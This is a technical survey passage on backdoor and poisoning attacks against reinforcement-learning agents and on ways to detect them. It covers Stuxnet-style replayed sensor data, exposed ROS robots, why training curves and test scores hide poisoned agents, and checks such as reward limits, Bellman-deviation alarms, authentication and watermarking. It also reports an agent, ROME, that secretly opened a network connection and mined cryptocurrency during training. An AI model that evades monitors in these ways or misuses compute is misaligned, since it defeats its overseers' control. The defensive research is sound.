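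*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested whether an attacker could plant an agent's backdoor even earlier, in the huge text collections used for a model's initial training. The attacker had no control over the later training, which was clean. In every set-up tested, attack success after that later training rose with model size. An attacker may therefore be able to poison an early stage without access to the developer's private training data.

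### False sensor readings in an industrial plant

The best-documented case of falsified sensor readings is Stuxnet, a malicious program aimed at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Langner's *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) analyses its code together with the design of the plant. One version infected the Siemens controllers that managed the valves and pressure sensors protecting the centrifuges. The attack code disconnected the controller's legitimate program from its real inputs and outputs, and let it run only when that suited the attack.

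The code recorded normal sensor values and played them back during the attack. Langner's *Code complexity* (2010) reports that it could record up to 984 inputs for up to 15 seconds, though later analysis put the duration at 21 seconds. The number of inputs matches the number of centrifuges that one controller could manage. Langner notes that neither the legitimate program nor the operators at their screens could tell that they had lost control, and no alarms went off.

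How much damage the code did is uncertain, though its purpose is much clearer. Langner writes that nobody outside knows how many controllers were infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded at Natanz in 2009 could have had other causes.

The same kind of deception remains possible on newer equipment. In the 2024 paper *Nope S7ill Not Secure*, researchers showed that they could load a malicious program onto the latest version of this Siemens product line while the devices kept reporting normal-looking values to their users.

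Stuxnet shows that a capable attacker can control both the sensor readings and the commands in a working plant. It is not an example of a planted backdoor, because the controllers ran a fixed program and did not learn from the false readings.

### Robots exposed to the internet

The best evidence about attackers' access to robots comes from surveys of the Robot Operating System (ROS), software that passes messages between a robot's sensors, control programs and motors. The robots in both reinforcement learning studies above use it. The designers of the original version left out security features, and its central program accepts connections without authentication. An intruder on an exposed system may be able to read sensor data, send false data or move the robot.

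DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (*Scanning the Internet for ROS*, 2018) searched the whole public internet three times in late 2017 and early 2018. They found between 102 and 144 exposed systems per scan, more than 70% of them at universities or research institutions. Two of the robots belonged to the researchers' own laboratory, which had not meant to put them online. With another group's permission, the researchers viewed camera images from its robot and moved it remotely.

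Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the search in late 2023 (*Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*) and found about 194 systems per scan. About 57 of these were cleaning robots, which were missing from the earlier results and account for most of the increase. Of the 381 different systems found across the three scans, 240 appeared only once, so a single scan misses many systems that are exposed at other times.

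About 31 systems per scan were running simulations. These are the most relevant to backdoors, because developers usually train agents in simulators. Neither survey reports whether an agent was learning on any of them, so the counts of reachable systems don't show how many training runs an outsider could poison.

A newer version, ROS 2, supports encryption and access control. According to *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), teams often go without them because they are so burdensome to set up. The same survey reports that the security firm Alias Robotics found 643 publicly reachable services of the type that carries ROS 2 messages, in 34 countries. Even a fully secured system protects messages only after they enter it. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) notes that encryption does not establish that a sensor reading matches the robot's real surroundings.

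### Whether anyone has done this to a deployed agent

None of the experiments, surveys and incident reports described here identifies a backdoor an attacker planted in a deployed agent by tampering with its observations during training. Brown University's *ROS Internet Mapping Project*, an undated page by the team that ran the first survey, states that the team knew of no attacks of any kind on ROS outside research.

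Chen and colleagues looked for attackers more directly by setting up decoy ROS systems around the world and recording who contacted them. Some visitors were scanning specifically for ROS, but the researchers did not believe that any of these had malicious intent. However, the decoys had no learning agent in which an attacker could plant a backdoor. They ran a tutorial program that sends a short message once a second.

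How much the lack of reports shows depends on how likely a real case would be to become public. If $k$ attacks have taken place and each has an independent probability $d$ of being discovered and reported, the probability of no reports is

$$(1-d)^k$$

Suppose there have been ten attacks. If each had a 50% chance of becoming public, the probability of hearing about none of them would be about 0.1%, so a lack of reports would be strong evidence that ten attacks had not happened. If each had only a 5% chance, that probability would be about 60%, and it would be only weak evidence.

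Nobody has measured $d$, but there are reasons to think it is low. A backdoor causes no incident until someone shows the agent its trigger. Even then, a delivery robot that drives into a shelf looks like one with a faulty sensor or a poor policy. At Natanz, which Stuxnet attacked, centrifuges broke so often that operators were used to seeing failed ones on their screens. Somebody submitted a sample of Stuxnet to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood at the time what it was.

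Unplanned behaviour can also escape notice during training. Lai and colleagues describe how ROME, an agent that Alibaba was training by reinforcement learning, opened a hidden network connection and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. The training monitoring systems missed this, and firewall alerts revealed it. No attacker was involved, but the behaviour was much more conspicuous than a backdoor that has not been triggered.

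Researchers who find an exposed system may also be unable to warn its owner. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts about 134,000 industrial control systems reachable from the internet. About 70% are on consumer and mobile networks, where registration details often name the telephone company instead of the organisation that runs the equipment.

The lack of reported attacks is evidence against the idea that they are common and cause obvious harm, since repeated accidents with the same cause would probably attract investigation. There may also be no reports because attackers have easier options. Someone who gets into an exposed ROS robot can often watch through its camera and drive it immediately, without poisoning its training and waiting for the finished policy to go into use.

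## What training curves can and cannot show

While the delivery robot trains, its developer usually watches graphs of the average return, the length of each episode, the network's loss, and perhaps the rewards themselves. The developer also pauses the learning from time to time to score the robot on test deliveries. These records take little effort to keep. Some published attacks would show up clearly in them, but the most successful ones mostly would not.

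### What tampering does to each record

An attack can change the average return because false rewards alter the total and because a poisoned agent may perform worse. The false rewards have very little effect on the average. In the Atari experiments of Kiourti and colleagues, the attacker altered as few as one step in 4,000. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each alteration changes a reward from 0 to +1 or −1, the average return moves by at most 0.25. For comparison, the clean Breakout agents in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* averaged 476.5 points, with a standard deviation of 9.4.

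The logged return may leave out the false rewards. SleeperNets and Q-Incept alter the record of an episode after it has ended, so the logged total is the true one if the developer's program adds up rewards as the simulator produces them, but includes the false rewards if the program adds up what the learning algorithm receives. A developer who keeps both totals can compare them, and an unexplained difference would be good evidence of tampering between the simulator and the learning algorithm.

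Episode length is a poor sign of a backdoor in Breakout. The trigger appeared only occasionally during training, and one wrong move seldom loses a life, so episodes could stay long. Length is more informative in tasks like motorway merging, where a crash ends the episode. But Q-Incept only writes the target action into the record, so it causes no crash.

Daze makes the agent's step count slightly higher than the simulator's. When the agent obeys the trigger, the malicious simulator returns the ordinary observation without advancing the simulation, so only the agent's count goes up. With the trigger in 1% of steps, the two counts would differ by about 1% at most, which is too little to notice on a graph of episode length. Comparing the counts directly could reveal the difference, but only if the malicious simulator reported its count accurately.

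The loss usually includes the squared difference between the return the network predicted and the return it got, averaged over many steps. Suppose this difference is normally about 1, and false rewards raise it to 6 in 0.3% of steps. The average squared difference becomes

$$0.997\times 1^2+0.003\times 6^2\approx 1.1$$

A rise of a tenth in the loss is easy to miss because the loss fluctuates for many reasons unrelated to tampering. The rise would also fade as the network learned to predict the false rewards. This is only an illustration, since the experiments measured attack success and return, not loss.

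An attack can also slow training. Q-Incept trains a second network alongside the agent. In tests on Q\*bert, Rathbun and colleagues measured 730 simulation steps per second with Q-Incept, compared with 1,038 with SleeperNets and 987 with TrojDRL. A developer who knew the program's normal speed on the same machine might notice a slowdown this large, but another program running in the background could also cause it.

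### Why a poisoned agent can score normally

Good scores fail to rule out a backdoor for three reasons, and fixing one of them does not fix the others.

The attacker tampers with very few steps, so the training graphs barely change. In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues point out that the developer sees the return during training, so a successful attack needs a return curve that matches a clean agent's. They describe their attack's curves on motorway merging and the robot car as indistinguishable from clean ones. With Daze, the simulator moves the agent at random only when the agent ignores the trigger, so the tampering also tends to become rarer as the agent learns to obey it. Much of the harm to the return therefore comes early, when a clean agent performs badly too.

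The test deliveries don't contain the trigger, so running more of them makes the score more precise without revealing the backdoor. For the same reason, Kalra and colleagues call traditional evaluation metrics insufficient.

Even a few accidental appearances of the trigger might not reveal the backdoor. In Kiourti and colleagues' tests, the Breakout agent poisoned by the weaker attacker lasted an average of 621 states without the trigger and 26 with it. If the trigger appeared in 1% of test games and stayed on, the average would fall only to about 615. The standard deviation was 463, so a tester would need a very large number of games to notice the drop.

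Finally, the developer rarely has an untampered run for comparison. Researchers train clean agents for this purpose, but a developer with a malicious simulator gets a tampered run every time. Rathbun and colleagues note that this also rules out defences that need clean data. The developer could train in a different simulator, but differences in its physics might also change the scores.

Published scores are a poor baseline for judging a training curve. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) describes earlier findings that different implementations of the same algorithm can give drastically different results, even with the same settings.

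A developer with a trusted copy of the environment could repeat the suspect run there with the same random seed, the number that fixes a program's sequence of random choices. If runs with the same seed always gave identical results, this would be a much more sensitive test, because any difference would be a warning. But *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a seed alone does not fix a program's results, and that exact repetition is often impractical on graphics processors.

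Training runs that differ only in their random seed can give very different results. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) reports ten such runs of one algorithm on Half Cheetah. When the researchers split them into two groups of five, the average learning curves looked drastically different, and a statistical test gave a p-value of 0.0016. Colas and colleagues also found a significant difference (p = 0.031) between two groups of five runs on the same task, although both groups used exactly the same program.

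### How many runs would reveal a small loss

Suppose the developer does have trustworthy clean runs. In the Daze experiments on Half Cheetah, five clean agents had an average return of 1,736.3 (standard deviation 95.2), and five poisoned agents averaged 1,627.8 (standard deviation 100.0). The poisoned agents scored 108.5 points lower, or about 6%.

Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test for comparisons like this, because it allows the two groups to vary by different amounts. The test divides the difference by its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the whole experiment:

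$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{100.0^2}{5}+\frac{95.2^2}{5}}\approx 62,\qquad t=\frac{108.5}{62}\approx 1.8$$

With groups this small, $t$ must exceed about 2.3 to be significant at the usual 5% level. The p-value is about 0.12, so two groups of clean agents would differ by at least this much in roughly one comparison in eight.

The 95% confidence interval for the loss in benign return under Daze runs from −34 to 251 points, so the data are compatible with a slight gain and also with a loss of about 14%. Rathbun and colleagues write that the agents' benign return did not drop, but five runs per group were too few to tell.

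If the true loss is 108.5 points, the number of runs needed in each group is approximately

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(100.0^2+95.2^2)}{108.5^2}\approx 13$$

The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the loss. With five runs per group, that chance is about one in three.

Thirteen runs may be too few. Colas and colleagues show that a small trial often understates how much runs vary. In one of their examples, a comparison needs 17 runs per group, but a researcher who underestimated the standard deviations by 40% would calculate that 7 are enough. If the standard deviations used here were also 40% too low, the requirement would rise from 13 runs to about 35. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 runs to estimate the spread, whereas *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests starting with about ten.

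The calculation also assumes that the standard deviations measure the spread between training runs. The paper reports only that they were computed over 100 trajectories and five training seeds. If they also include variation between episodes of the same agent, the agents differed less than the calculation assumes, and the loss would be easier to detect.

A developer usually has only one suspect agent. If it scored 1,628, it would be 1.1 standard deviations below the clean average. If clean scores follow a bell curve, about one clean agent in eight would score that low or lower. Testing the agent for longer would measure its score more precisely but would not show whether the low score came from tampering or an unlucky random seed.

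Two older attacks, adapted for continuous controls, lowered the return much more on the same task. Each row below compares five poisoned agents with the same five clean ones.

| Attack on Half Cheetah | Attack success | Average return (standard deviation) | Loss compared with clean agents | $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | 92.4% | 1,627.8 (100.0) | 6% | 1.8 |
| SleeperNets, adapted | 3.3% | 1,511.3 (91.5) | 13% | 3.8 |
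| TrojDRL, adapted | 20.3% | 604.4 (321.5) | 65% | 7.5 |

TrojDRL causes such a large performance loss that one run would normally be enough to raise suspicion. But the size of the loss doesn't reliably indicate how well the backdoor works. The agents with the smallest loss had by far the most reliable backdoor. Those under the SleeperNets attack performed clearly worse than normal, yet almost never obeyed the trigger.

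### When the records do expose an attack

The simplest useful test checks whether each reward lies between the lowest and highest values the environment can produce. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues ran SleeperNets and TrojDRL on Q\*bert without limiting the false rewards. The rewards reached +6 and −5, although the game's own rewards lie between 0 and 1 after the training program scales them. A range check would flag these values immediately. If the developer sets the limits correctly, the check will never flag a genuine reward, and it doesn't affect the agent's learning.

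The developer has to get the reward limits from the task itself, because limits estimated from the training data would widen to include any false rewards already there. The check should also come before any step that clips rewards. Otherwise, the log would contain only values within the normal range, even if someone had tampered with the rewards.

A check that rewards stay within the range for the whole task can miss a false reward at a particular step. In the Intersection task, where a wheeled robot waits for another to pass, the robot earns 200 for reaching its goal and loses 100 for a collision. A false reward of 150 in the middle of the crossing would pass the check, even though the robot can't earn that much there. A developer who has the reward formula and a trustworthy record of the robot's position could recalculate each reward and find the mismatch. Rathbun and colleagues expect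 checks on rewards to be fairly easy, because a reward is a single number and usually follows a fixed rule.

Neither check would detect Daze, because its rewards are all correct for what happened in the simulation. Q-Incept also passes the range check. Rathbun and colleagues warn that developers may feel falsely secure after seeing older attacks fail under reward limits.

The return itself reveals an attack when training goes badly wrong, as it did with TrojDRL on Half Cheetah and in car racing. It may be a less reliable sign of the adapted SleeperNets attack on Intersection, which succeeded 99.8% of the time and lowered the average return from 238.4 to 158.6. Rathbun and colleagues say that this drop makes the attack easy to detect. But the poisoned agents' returns had a standard deviation of 137.7, compared with 2.1 for the clean agents, which suggests that some of the five runs failed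 badly while others came close to normal. A developer who got one of the better runs might see nothing unusual.

A small loss is also easier to notice when clean agents' scores vary little. The loss under Daze on Half Cheetah was only about one standard deviation of the clean agents' scores, but a similar loss of about 5% on Intersection was more than five standard deviations. A developer with access to an honest simulator could therefore notice even a small loss on a task like Intersection, where clean agents nearly always get the same score.

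More tampering does not always lower the return. In eleven of the sixteen combinations of Daze settings tried on Hopper, the poisoned agents scored higher on average than the clean ones. Only the heaviest tampering brought the return far below normal, to 1,407.7 compared with 2,085.4 for the clean agents. The runs varied so much that even this difference is not statistically significant.

These results probably understate how often a real attack would disrupt training. In *Adversarial Inception*, Rathbun and colleagues chose poisoning rates that balanced attack success against return, after seeing that higher rates lowered the agent's return under at least one attack. An attacker with only one attempt could not tune the rate this way and might ruin the training run.

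### Equal scores do not mean equal behaviour

Most of these papers judge stealth by return alone, but two agents can earn the same return by behaving very differently. Rathbun and colleagues acknowledge in *SleeperNets* that stealth can be defined in several ways, and in *Adversarial Inception* that the most relevant definition can depend on the application.

The experiments also measure something weaker than the papers' own definition. The definition averages the size of the gap in value over all states, but the experiments compare average returns from the start of an episode, so gains in some places can cancel losses in others. Suppose a clean robot delivers ten parcels a day from either of two depots, while a poisoned robot delivers fourteen from the east depot and six from the west. If the poisoned robot starts equally often from each, its average is still ten, so the measured difference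 is zero. Averaging the size of the gap at each depot, as the definition does, gives a difference of four parcels.

The average can also hide how much an agent's performance varies between episodes. *Beyond Expected Return* (2023) argues for comparing policies by the whole distribution of their episode returns. A robot that delivers ten parcels every day and one that alternates between none and twenty have the same average, but most developers would investigate the second.

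*PNAct* (2025) adds safety to the definition of stealth. It studies agents that must keep a separate measure of cost, such as collisions, below a limit. A poisoned agent counts as stealthy only if it meets a condition on its reward and also stays within the safety limit when the trigger is absent. A robot that kept up its deliveries by driving dangerously close to people could pass a test based on return alone but fail this one.

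Defining stealth by return also gives the attacker more freedom. Wei and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't have to copy the original policy's behaviour can find more damaging policies. Their definition does, however, limit the attacker's later interference with the system. Each change to the probability of what happens next must be small enough that a statistical test with limited data could not distinguish it from normal variation.

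Comparing behaviour as well as scores would therefore make some attacks easier to notice. But it requires a clean policy for reference, and two clean robots trained with different seeds may learn different routes, so an unusual route is weak evidence of tampering. No measure of ordinary behaviour can rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored policy can match a clean one on every ordinary observation, as the construction with disjoint observations showed.

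### What the cheap checks would miss

The reward-range check is the best place for a developer to start, because it needs only two numbers and no clean runs. Comparing returns properly takes much more compute, since each extra data point requires a complete training run.

Running many statistical checks makes false alarms more likely. If a developer tests five independent measurements at the 5% level, a clean run has about a 23% chance of setting off at least one. Colas and colleagues recommend a stricter threshold when making several comparisons, but this makes small losses harder to detect.

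| Check | What the developer needs | What it can catch | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward range | The task's true limits | Very large false rewards, as in Q\*bert | False rewards within the limits; Daze |
| Recalculated rewards | The reward formula and a trustworthy record of events | False rewards of any size | Attacks that leave rewards correct, such as Daze |
| Reward totals from the simulator and the learner | A counter at each end | Rewards altered in between | Rewards altered before the first counter; attacks that leave rewards alone |
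| Average return | Several clean runs from a trusted environment | Failed runs and large losses | Small losses on tasks where clean runs vary |
| Spread of returns and safety costs | Records of individual episodes | Erratic or unsafe ordinary behaviour | A policy that behaves normally without the trigger |
| Longer evaluation | More test episodes | Weaknesses in ordinary performance | Any response to a trigger that never appears |

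## Detecting and preventing tampering on the sensor channel

Training records mostly show how much reward an agent earned. A developer can also check the observations to see whether the environment responds to the agent's actions as it should. Rani and Franceschetti developed an alarm based on this idea, with a mathematical guarantee. The alarm protects an agent that has already learned its task, so it is better suited to catching false readings in a working system than a backdoor during training.

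### Comparing expected value with observed value

Rani and Franceschetti's attacker invents the states it reports to the agent, using a model learned by listening to the system. If that model is slightly wrong, the invented states will on average be slightly better or worse than the agent has learned to expect. The detector looks for this difference in four steps:

1. Before any attack, the agent learns an estimate $\hat Q(s,a)$ of the best achievable value $Q^*(s,a)$. $\hat V(s)$ is the highest of these estimates in state $s$, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error in $\hat Q$ for any state and action.
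2. Once at work, the agent notes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$ after every action, and calculates the Bellman deviation $d=\hat Q(s,a)-r-\gamma\hat V(s')$.
3. It averages the deviations separately for each state and action, which gives $\bar d(s,a)$. It discards any combination it has met too rarely for the average to settle.
4. It raises an alarm if the largest average, ignoring the sign, exceeds $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$.

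The Bellman equation implies that the deviations should average zero if the agent's values are correct and nobody is tampering. Suppose the discount factor is 0.4 and the agent expects a return of 6 from stepping right. If it earns 4 and reaches a state worth 5, the deviation is $6-4-0.4\times5=0$. A single nonzero deviation means little, because the same action can lead to different states by chance, but averaging evens out this variation.

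The alarm bound comes from the agent's own errors. With no attack, the average settles at

$$\bar d(s,a)\to\big[\hat Q(s,a)-Q^*(s,a)\big]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s')-\hat V(s')\big].$$

The first part is at most $\varepsilon$ in size and the second at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, so the average should not stay above $(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ for long if the sensor feed is untampered.

An attack adds a third part. Let $\Phi(s,a)$ be the difference between what $r+\gamma V^*(s')$ averages in the real environment and what it averages in the attacker's model. The agent's own errors can hide some of this shift, but at least $\Phi(s,a)-(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$ remains visible. The visible part is certain to exceed the alarm bound if the smallest shift, $\Phi_{\min}$, satisfies

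$$\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon.$$

Rani and Franceschetti prove that, under this condition, the probability that the detector catches the attack without false alarms approaches 1 as the agent keeps observing. If the agent does not know $\varepsilon$ exactly, it can use an overestimate, but this raises the alarm bound.

The condition uses the smallest shift because the guarantee has to hold whichever states the agent visits. The detector can also catch some attacks that don't meet the condition, because one large shift at a state and action that come up often would set off the alarm.

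With a discount factor of 0.4 and a value error of 0.1, the alarm bound is $1.4\times0.1=0.14$. An attacker who tampers all the time is certain to be caught only if the false states shift every value by more than 0.28.

Occasional tampering is harder to detect, because honest steps dilute the average. If the attacker tampers for a fraction $\nu$ of the time, the condition becomes $\nu\Phi_{\min}>2(1+\gamma)\varepsilon$. For tampering 1% of the time that shifts values by 1, the agent's error must be below

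$$\frac{0.01\times1}{2\times1.4}\approx0.0036.$$

This is 28 times smaller than the error of 0.1 in the first example. The error shrinks with the square root of the agent's experience, so the agent would need about 784 times as much experience to reach it. Most published backdoor attacks altered well under 1% of training steps.

The attacker's model error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{t_b}$ after $t_b$ steps of listening, the same rate at which the agent's value error shrinks over $t_a$ steps of learning, $1/\sqrt{t_a}$. To stay ahead, the agent must therefore train in proportion to how long the attacker listens, so ten times as much listening requires ten times as much training. Rani and Franceschetti state that no detector can improve on this proportion, but their proof relies on the condition above, which is a condition of their own detector.

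They also find that the required learning time is proportional to $(1+\gamma)^2/(1-\gamma)^3$, which is about 9 at a discount factor of 0.4 and about 4 million at 0.99. The proof treats the size of the values as fixed, but a higher discount factor makes the values, and therefore the shifts, larger. So the formula probably exaggerates the difficulty for far-sighted agents, though their task is still likely to be harder than the one in the paper's simulation.

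That simulation uses a walker on 11 positions, numbered −5 to 5. The walker earns 5 points at position 0 and one point less for every position further out. It can step left, step right or stay, and it ends up where it intended 60% of the time, one position off 30% of the time and two positions off 10% of the time. The discount factor is 0.4. In the first test, the agent had learned from 5,000 steps and the attacker from 1,000. The largest average deviation stayed below the alarm bound without an attack and settled above it with one.

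Rani and Franceschetti then varied both learning times and ran 1,000 trials for each combination. As the theory predicts, a nearly straight line separated the combinations in which the agent usually detected the attack from those in which it usually did not. They report how often the agent detected attacks in these trials, but not how often it raised false alarms.

The walker also illustrates a blind spot. Positions −2 and 2 have the same reward and the same value, so reporting one as the other causes no deviation, even though it would make the walker step the wrong way.

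### When the tampering starts before the learning

The detector relies on values that the agent learned before any tampering, so it has no clean baseline if an attacker poisons training. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) assumes that an agent trained on falsified observations learns the best policy for the false environment. The agent's values then fit that environment too, so its deviations shrink towards zero as it learns and do not trigger an alarm.

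After training, a poisoned agent may have correct values for ordinary states and false ones for triggered states, as in the theory behind SleeperNets. If the finished robot sees the trigger, turns right and hits a shelf, the deviation could be large. But the detector uses averages and discards rare combinations, so the robot might have to hit the shelf many times before the detector flags the problem. The robot would also need to keep receiving rewards while in use. PPO, which most of the backdoor experiments used, does not estimate a separate value for each action, so a developer would have to train an extra network for the detector.

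A developer could instead learn trustworthy values in a clean environment and use them to check a suspect one. If the clean environment has the same task, though, the developer could usually train the agent there. The check would be more useful when the clean environment is too slow or expensive for a full training run, as is often the case with a physical robot.

Even then, the current detector works only when the agent can list all its possible states and encounters them repeatedly. A robot with a camera rarely receives exactly the same image twice. Rani and Franceschetti leave neural networks and continuous states to future work. Their guarantee also applies only in the long run, so it doesn't limit how much harm the attacker can do before the average settles.

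### False observations that no test can distinguish

An attacker with a perfect model would cause no shift in value. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied this case more generally in *Illusory Attacks*, which they later revised. Their attacker deceives a trained agent rather than planting a backdoor, but the limits they found apply to any attempt to detect tampering from the observations alone.

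They show that such a person can test three things:

- whether each observation is one that the real environment could produce
- whether each observation follows from the previous one and the agent's action with the right probability
- whether earlier observations make no further difference, as the Markov property requires

A stream of false observations that passes all three is statistically indistinguishable from a real one, even though what is actually happening to the agent may be completely different.

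For example, suppose a delivery robot starts each day at the east or west end of a symmetrical corridor, with equal probability, and an attacker always shows it the opposite end. The robot still sees the east end on half of all days. If the attacker keeps showing exactly what the robot would see if it had started at the false end, each image follows correctly from the previous image and the robot's action, while the robot drives into the end wall. Franzmeyer and colleagues call this a perfect illusory attack.

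They also prove that some environments do not allow a statistically undetectable attack. For example, if the robot always started at the east end, a view of the west end would immediately reveal the tampering. They therefore developed a second version, the ε-illusory attack, which permits a small statistical difference and learns to do as much harm as possible within that limit.

The researchers tested both versions on four simulated control tasks, with an automated detector trained on untampered episodes. They set it to raise a false alarm in about 3% of clean episodes. The older attack in the table searches for the most damaging changes to each observation without keeping the sequence consistent. Each cell gives the share of episodes the detector flagged, then the agent's average return.

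| Task | No attack | Older attack | ε-illusory attack | Perfect illusory attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3.2% / 500 | 100% / 9 | 3.7% / 11 | 3.1% / 30 |
| Pendulum | 3.2% / −189 | 100% / −1,387 | 3.6% / −980 | 3.0% / −1,205 |
| Half Cheetah | 3.1% / 2,595 | 100% / −1,644 | 0% / −241 | 2.9% / 6 |
| Hopper | 2.8% / 958 | 95.6% / −762 | 1.6% / −261 | 3.1% / 679 |

The detector flagged the illusory attacks at most half a percentage point more often than clean episodes. Consistency sometimes limited the harm. On Hopper, the perfect attack lowered the return by only 29%, while the older attack made it negative.

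Ten university students watched short videos of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked 34% of the clean videos as different, 32% of those altered by an ε-illusory attack, and more than 80% of those altered by two older attacks. The study is weak evidence about professional operators because the CartPole clips were only ten frames long and the students misjudged about a third of the clean videos.

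The attacker in these experiments could replace every part of the observation and knew exactly how the environment worked. An attacker who has to learn how the environment works by eavesdropping will make errors, which a detector like Rani and Franceschetti's might find. Franzmeyer and colleagues also assume that the agent receives no trustworthy reward after training. A robot that received such a reward would detect the collision penalties.

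A backdoor trigger is easier to recognise in one respect, because the proofs described earlier require triggered observations to differ from all ordinary ones. If the developer knew every ordinary observation, a triggered one would fail the first of the three tests. Nobody has such a list for a camera, so a detector can only estimate which images are unusual.

If an attacker controls everything an agent observes, no analysis of those observations is certain to expose the attacker, so Franzmeyer and colleagues recommend giving the agent some information that the attacker cannot reach. The original workshop version, *Illusionary Attacks on Sequential Decision Makers and Countermeasures* (Franzmeyer, Henriques and colleagues, 2022), gives the example of a rescue robot. An attacker might falsify the robot's camera images but have no access to its internal accelerometers, which would register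 a fall or a collision.

### Authenticating messages

The most direct protection against an interceptor is to detect altered messages. The sender and receiver share a secret key, and the sender uses it to calculate a short code, called an authentication tag, from each message. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. If each message also contains a counter, the receiver can reject old messages that an interceptor resends. An interceptor without the key can still block or delay messages, but cannot change an image, reward or command without the receiver noticing.

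If the simulator and the learner authenticated their messages in both directions, a man in the middle who controlled only the link between them could not carry out TrojDRL's weaker attack.

Authenticating sensor data cannot stop a compromised source from signing false data. Daze, for example, adds the trigger inside the malicious simulator, which would hold a valid key, so every altered observation would arrive with a correct tag. A tag also does not help against a printed patch on the floor, because the camera records the scene accurately. And an attacker with access to the training machine's memory, as SleeperNets and Q-Incept assume, can change the data after the receiver has checked it.

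Digital signatures give similar protection to stored datasets. A valid signature shows that the data came from the holder of a particular key (its provenance) and that nobody has changed it since it was signed. Checking signatures would reveal tampering with a shared dataset on a download server, but not tampering by the publisher before signing, and the publisher is the attacker in Gong and colleagues' experiments. Signatures would also not protect a language-model agent that calls an attacker's server, because the reply really does come from that server.

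### Comparing independent sensors

Separate sensors can help when one of the sources is false. If three cameras show the same corridor and one shows something else, the robot can ignore the odd one out. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) requires the total number of sensors $N$ to be more than twice the number attacked, $M$:

$$N>2M$$

With five sensors, for example, the method can tolerate two false ones without knowing in advance which they are.

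If the sensors measure different things, having a majority of them free of tampering does not guarantee that the true state can be identified. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) gives an example with five sensors, two of them under attack. The first sensor's reading would be the same in either of two possible states. The second and third sensors' readings are consistent with one state, and the fourth and fifth with the other. Either pair could be the one under attack, so the true state cannot be determined from the readings.

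Some methods need fewer honest sensors. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (2023) requires only one, provided that the honest sensors would always be enough to determine the state without noise and that the developer knows the limits of the noise. It calculates a set of possible states that is certain to include the true one. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) reports that, under certain conditions, two methods can recover the exact state even when attackers control more than half of the sensors.

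These methods rely on independent sensors, which a simulator cannot provide. Ten simulated cameras add no protection if one malicious program draws all ten images. The same applies to real sensors whose readings all pass through one compromised computer.

Comparing sensors also does not detect a trigger that is physically present. For instance, the floor patch in Huang and colleagues' experiment does not contradict the robot's laser readings. Each sensor measures correctly, and the backdoor is in how the policy responds to the patch.

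### Adding a secret signal to the commands

A replayed sensor recording, such as the one Stuxnet used at Natanz, can look normal. Engineers can expose a replay by adding small, secret random changes, called a watermark, to the motor commands and checking that the sensors show the effects. If a delivery robot's program keeps nudging the steering at random, a live camera image shifts slightly with each nudge, while a recording shows the effects of older nudges.

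*A Dynamic Watermarking Technique for Matching Communication Addresses with Cars* (2025) explains the method with a simple system, whose output $y$ follows

$$y_{t+1}=a\,y_t+b\,(u_t+e_t)+w_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the ordinary command, $e_t$ is the secret random change, $w_t$ is noise, and $a$ and $b$ are known numbers. If no one has tampered with the sensor, subtracting the effects of the previous reading and the ordinary command from the next reading leaves $be_t+w_t$. The covariance of this remainder with $e_t$ is $b\sigma_e^2$, where $\sigma_e^2$ is the variance of $e_t$. In a replay, the covariance is zero because the recording is independent of the current $e_t$.

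Tests for sensor tampering need careful design. In simulations of self-driving vehicles, the method in *Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol, Porter and colleagues, 2017) could tell a sensor attack from wind, but badly designed tests could not.

No simple equation like the one above describes a robot that works from images. In *Dynamic Watermarking and Action-Conditioned Latent Dynamics for Secure Vision-Based Controllers*, Parameshwaran, Aftabi and colleagues (2026) instead trained a neural network to predict how a compressed version of the camera image should change after each command. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that reaches for a target while avoiding a moving human arm. A second learned policy chooses the strength of the watermark to balance detection against disturbance to the task. *DynaMark* (2025) had already used reinforcement learning in a similar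 way for industrial machine tools.

With the watermark, the system detected 29 of 30 replay attacks after they began, with a median delay of 1.23 seconds. In the remaining episode, it raised an alarm before the attack started. Without the watermark, it detected none of the 30. In a separate test, the researchers let the detector stop the arm. The arm came within 3 cm of the person in 20 of 30 attacks when it kept moving, and in none when it stopped.

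The system also raised a false alarm in 6 of 30 clean episodes, or 20%. At that rate, if one episode in a hundred were attacked, there would be about 20 false alarms for every real one. The robot would often stop for no reason, and its operators might start to ignore the alarm.

The attacker in this experiment could not see the secret signal. Das, Dey and Chatterjee (2023), in *On the detection of the presence of malicious components in cyber-physical systems*, note that attackers may be able to hide forever if they control all the actuators, know the system, and see every state and command. A malicious simulator is in almost the same position, because it receives every command and produces every state.

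A watermark shows only that the sensor feed responds to the current commands. If an interceptor adds a small mark to an otherwise genuine live image, the scene still moves correctly with every nudge, so the check can pass while the agent sees a trigger. Daze, by contrast, sometimes ignores the agent's commands, which a watermark might reveal, but only if the developer had a trustworthy model of how the simulator should respond.

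### Inspecting the simulator

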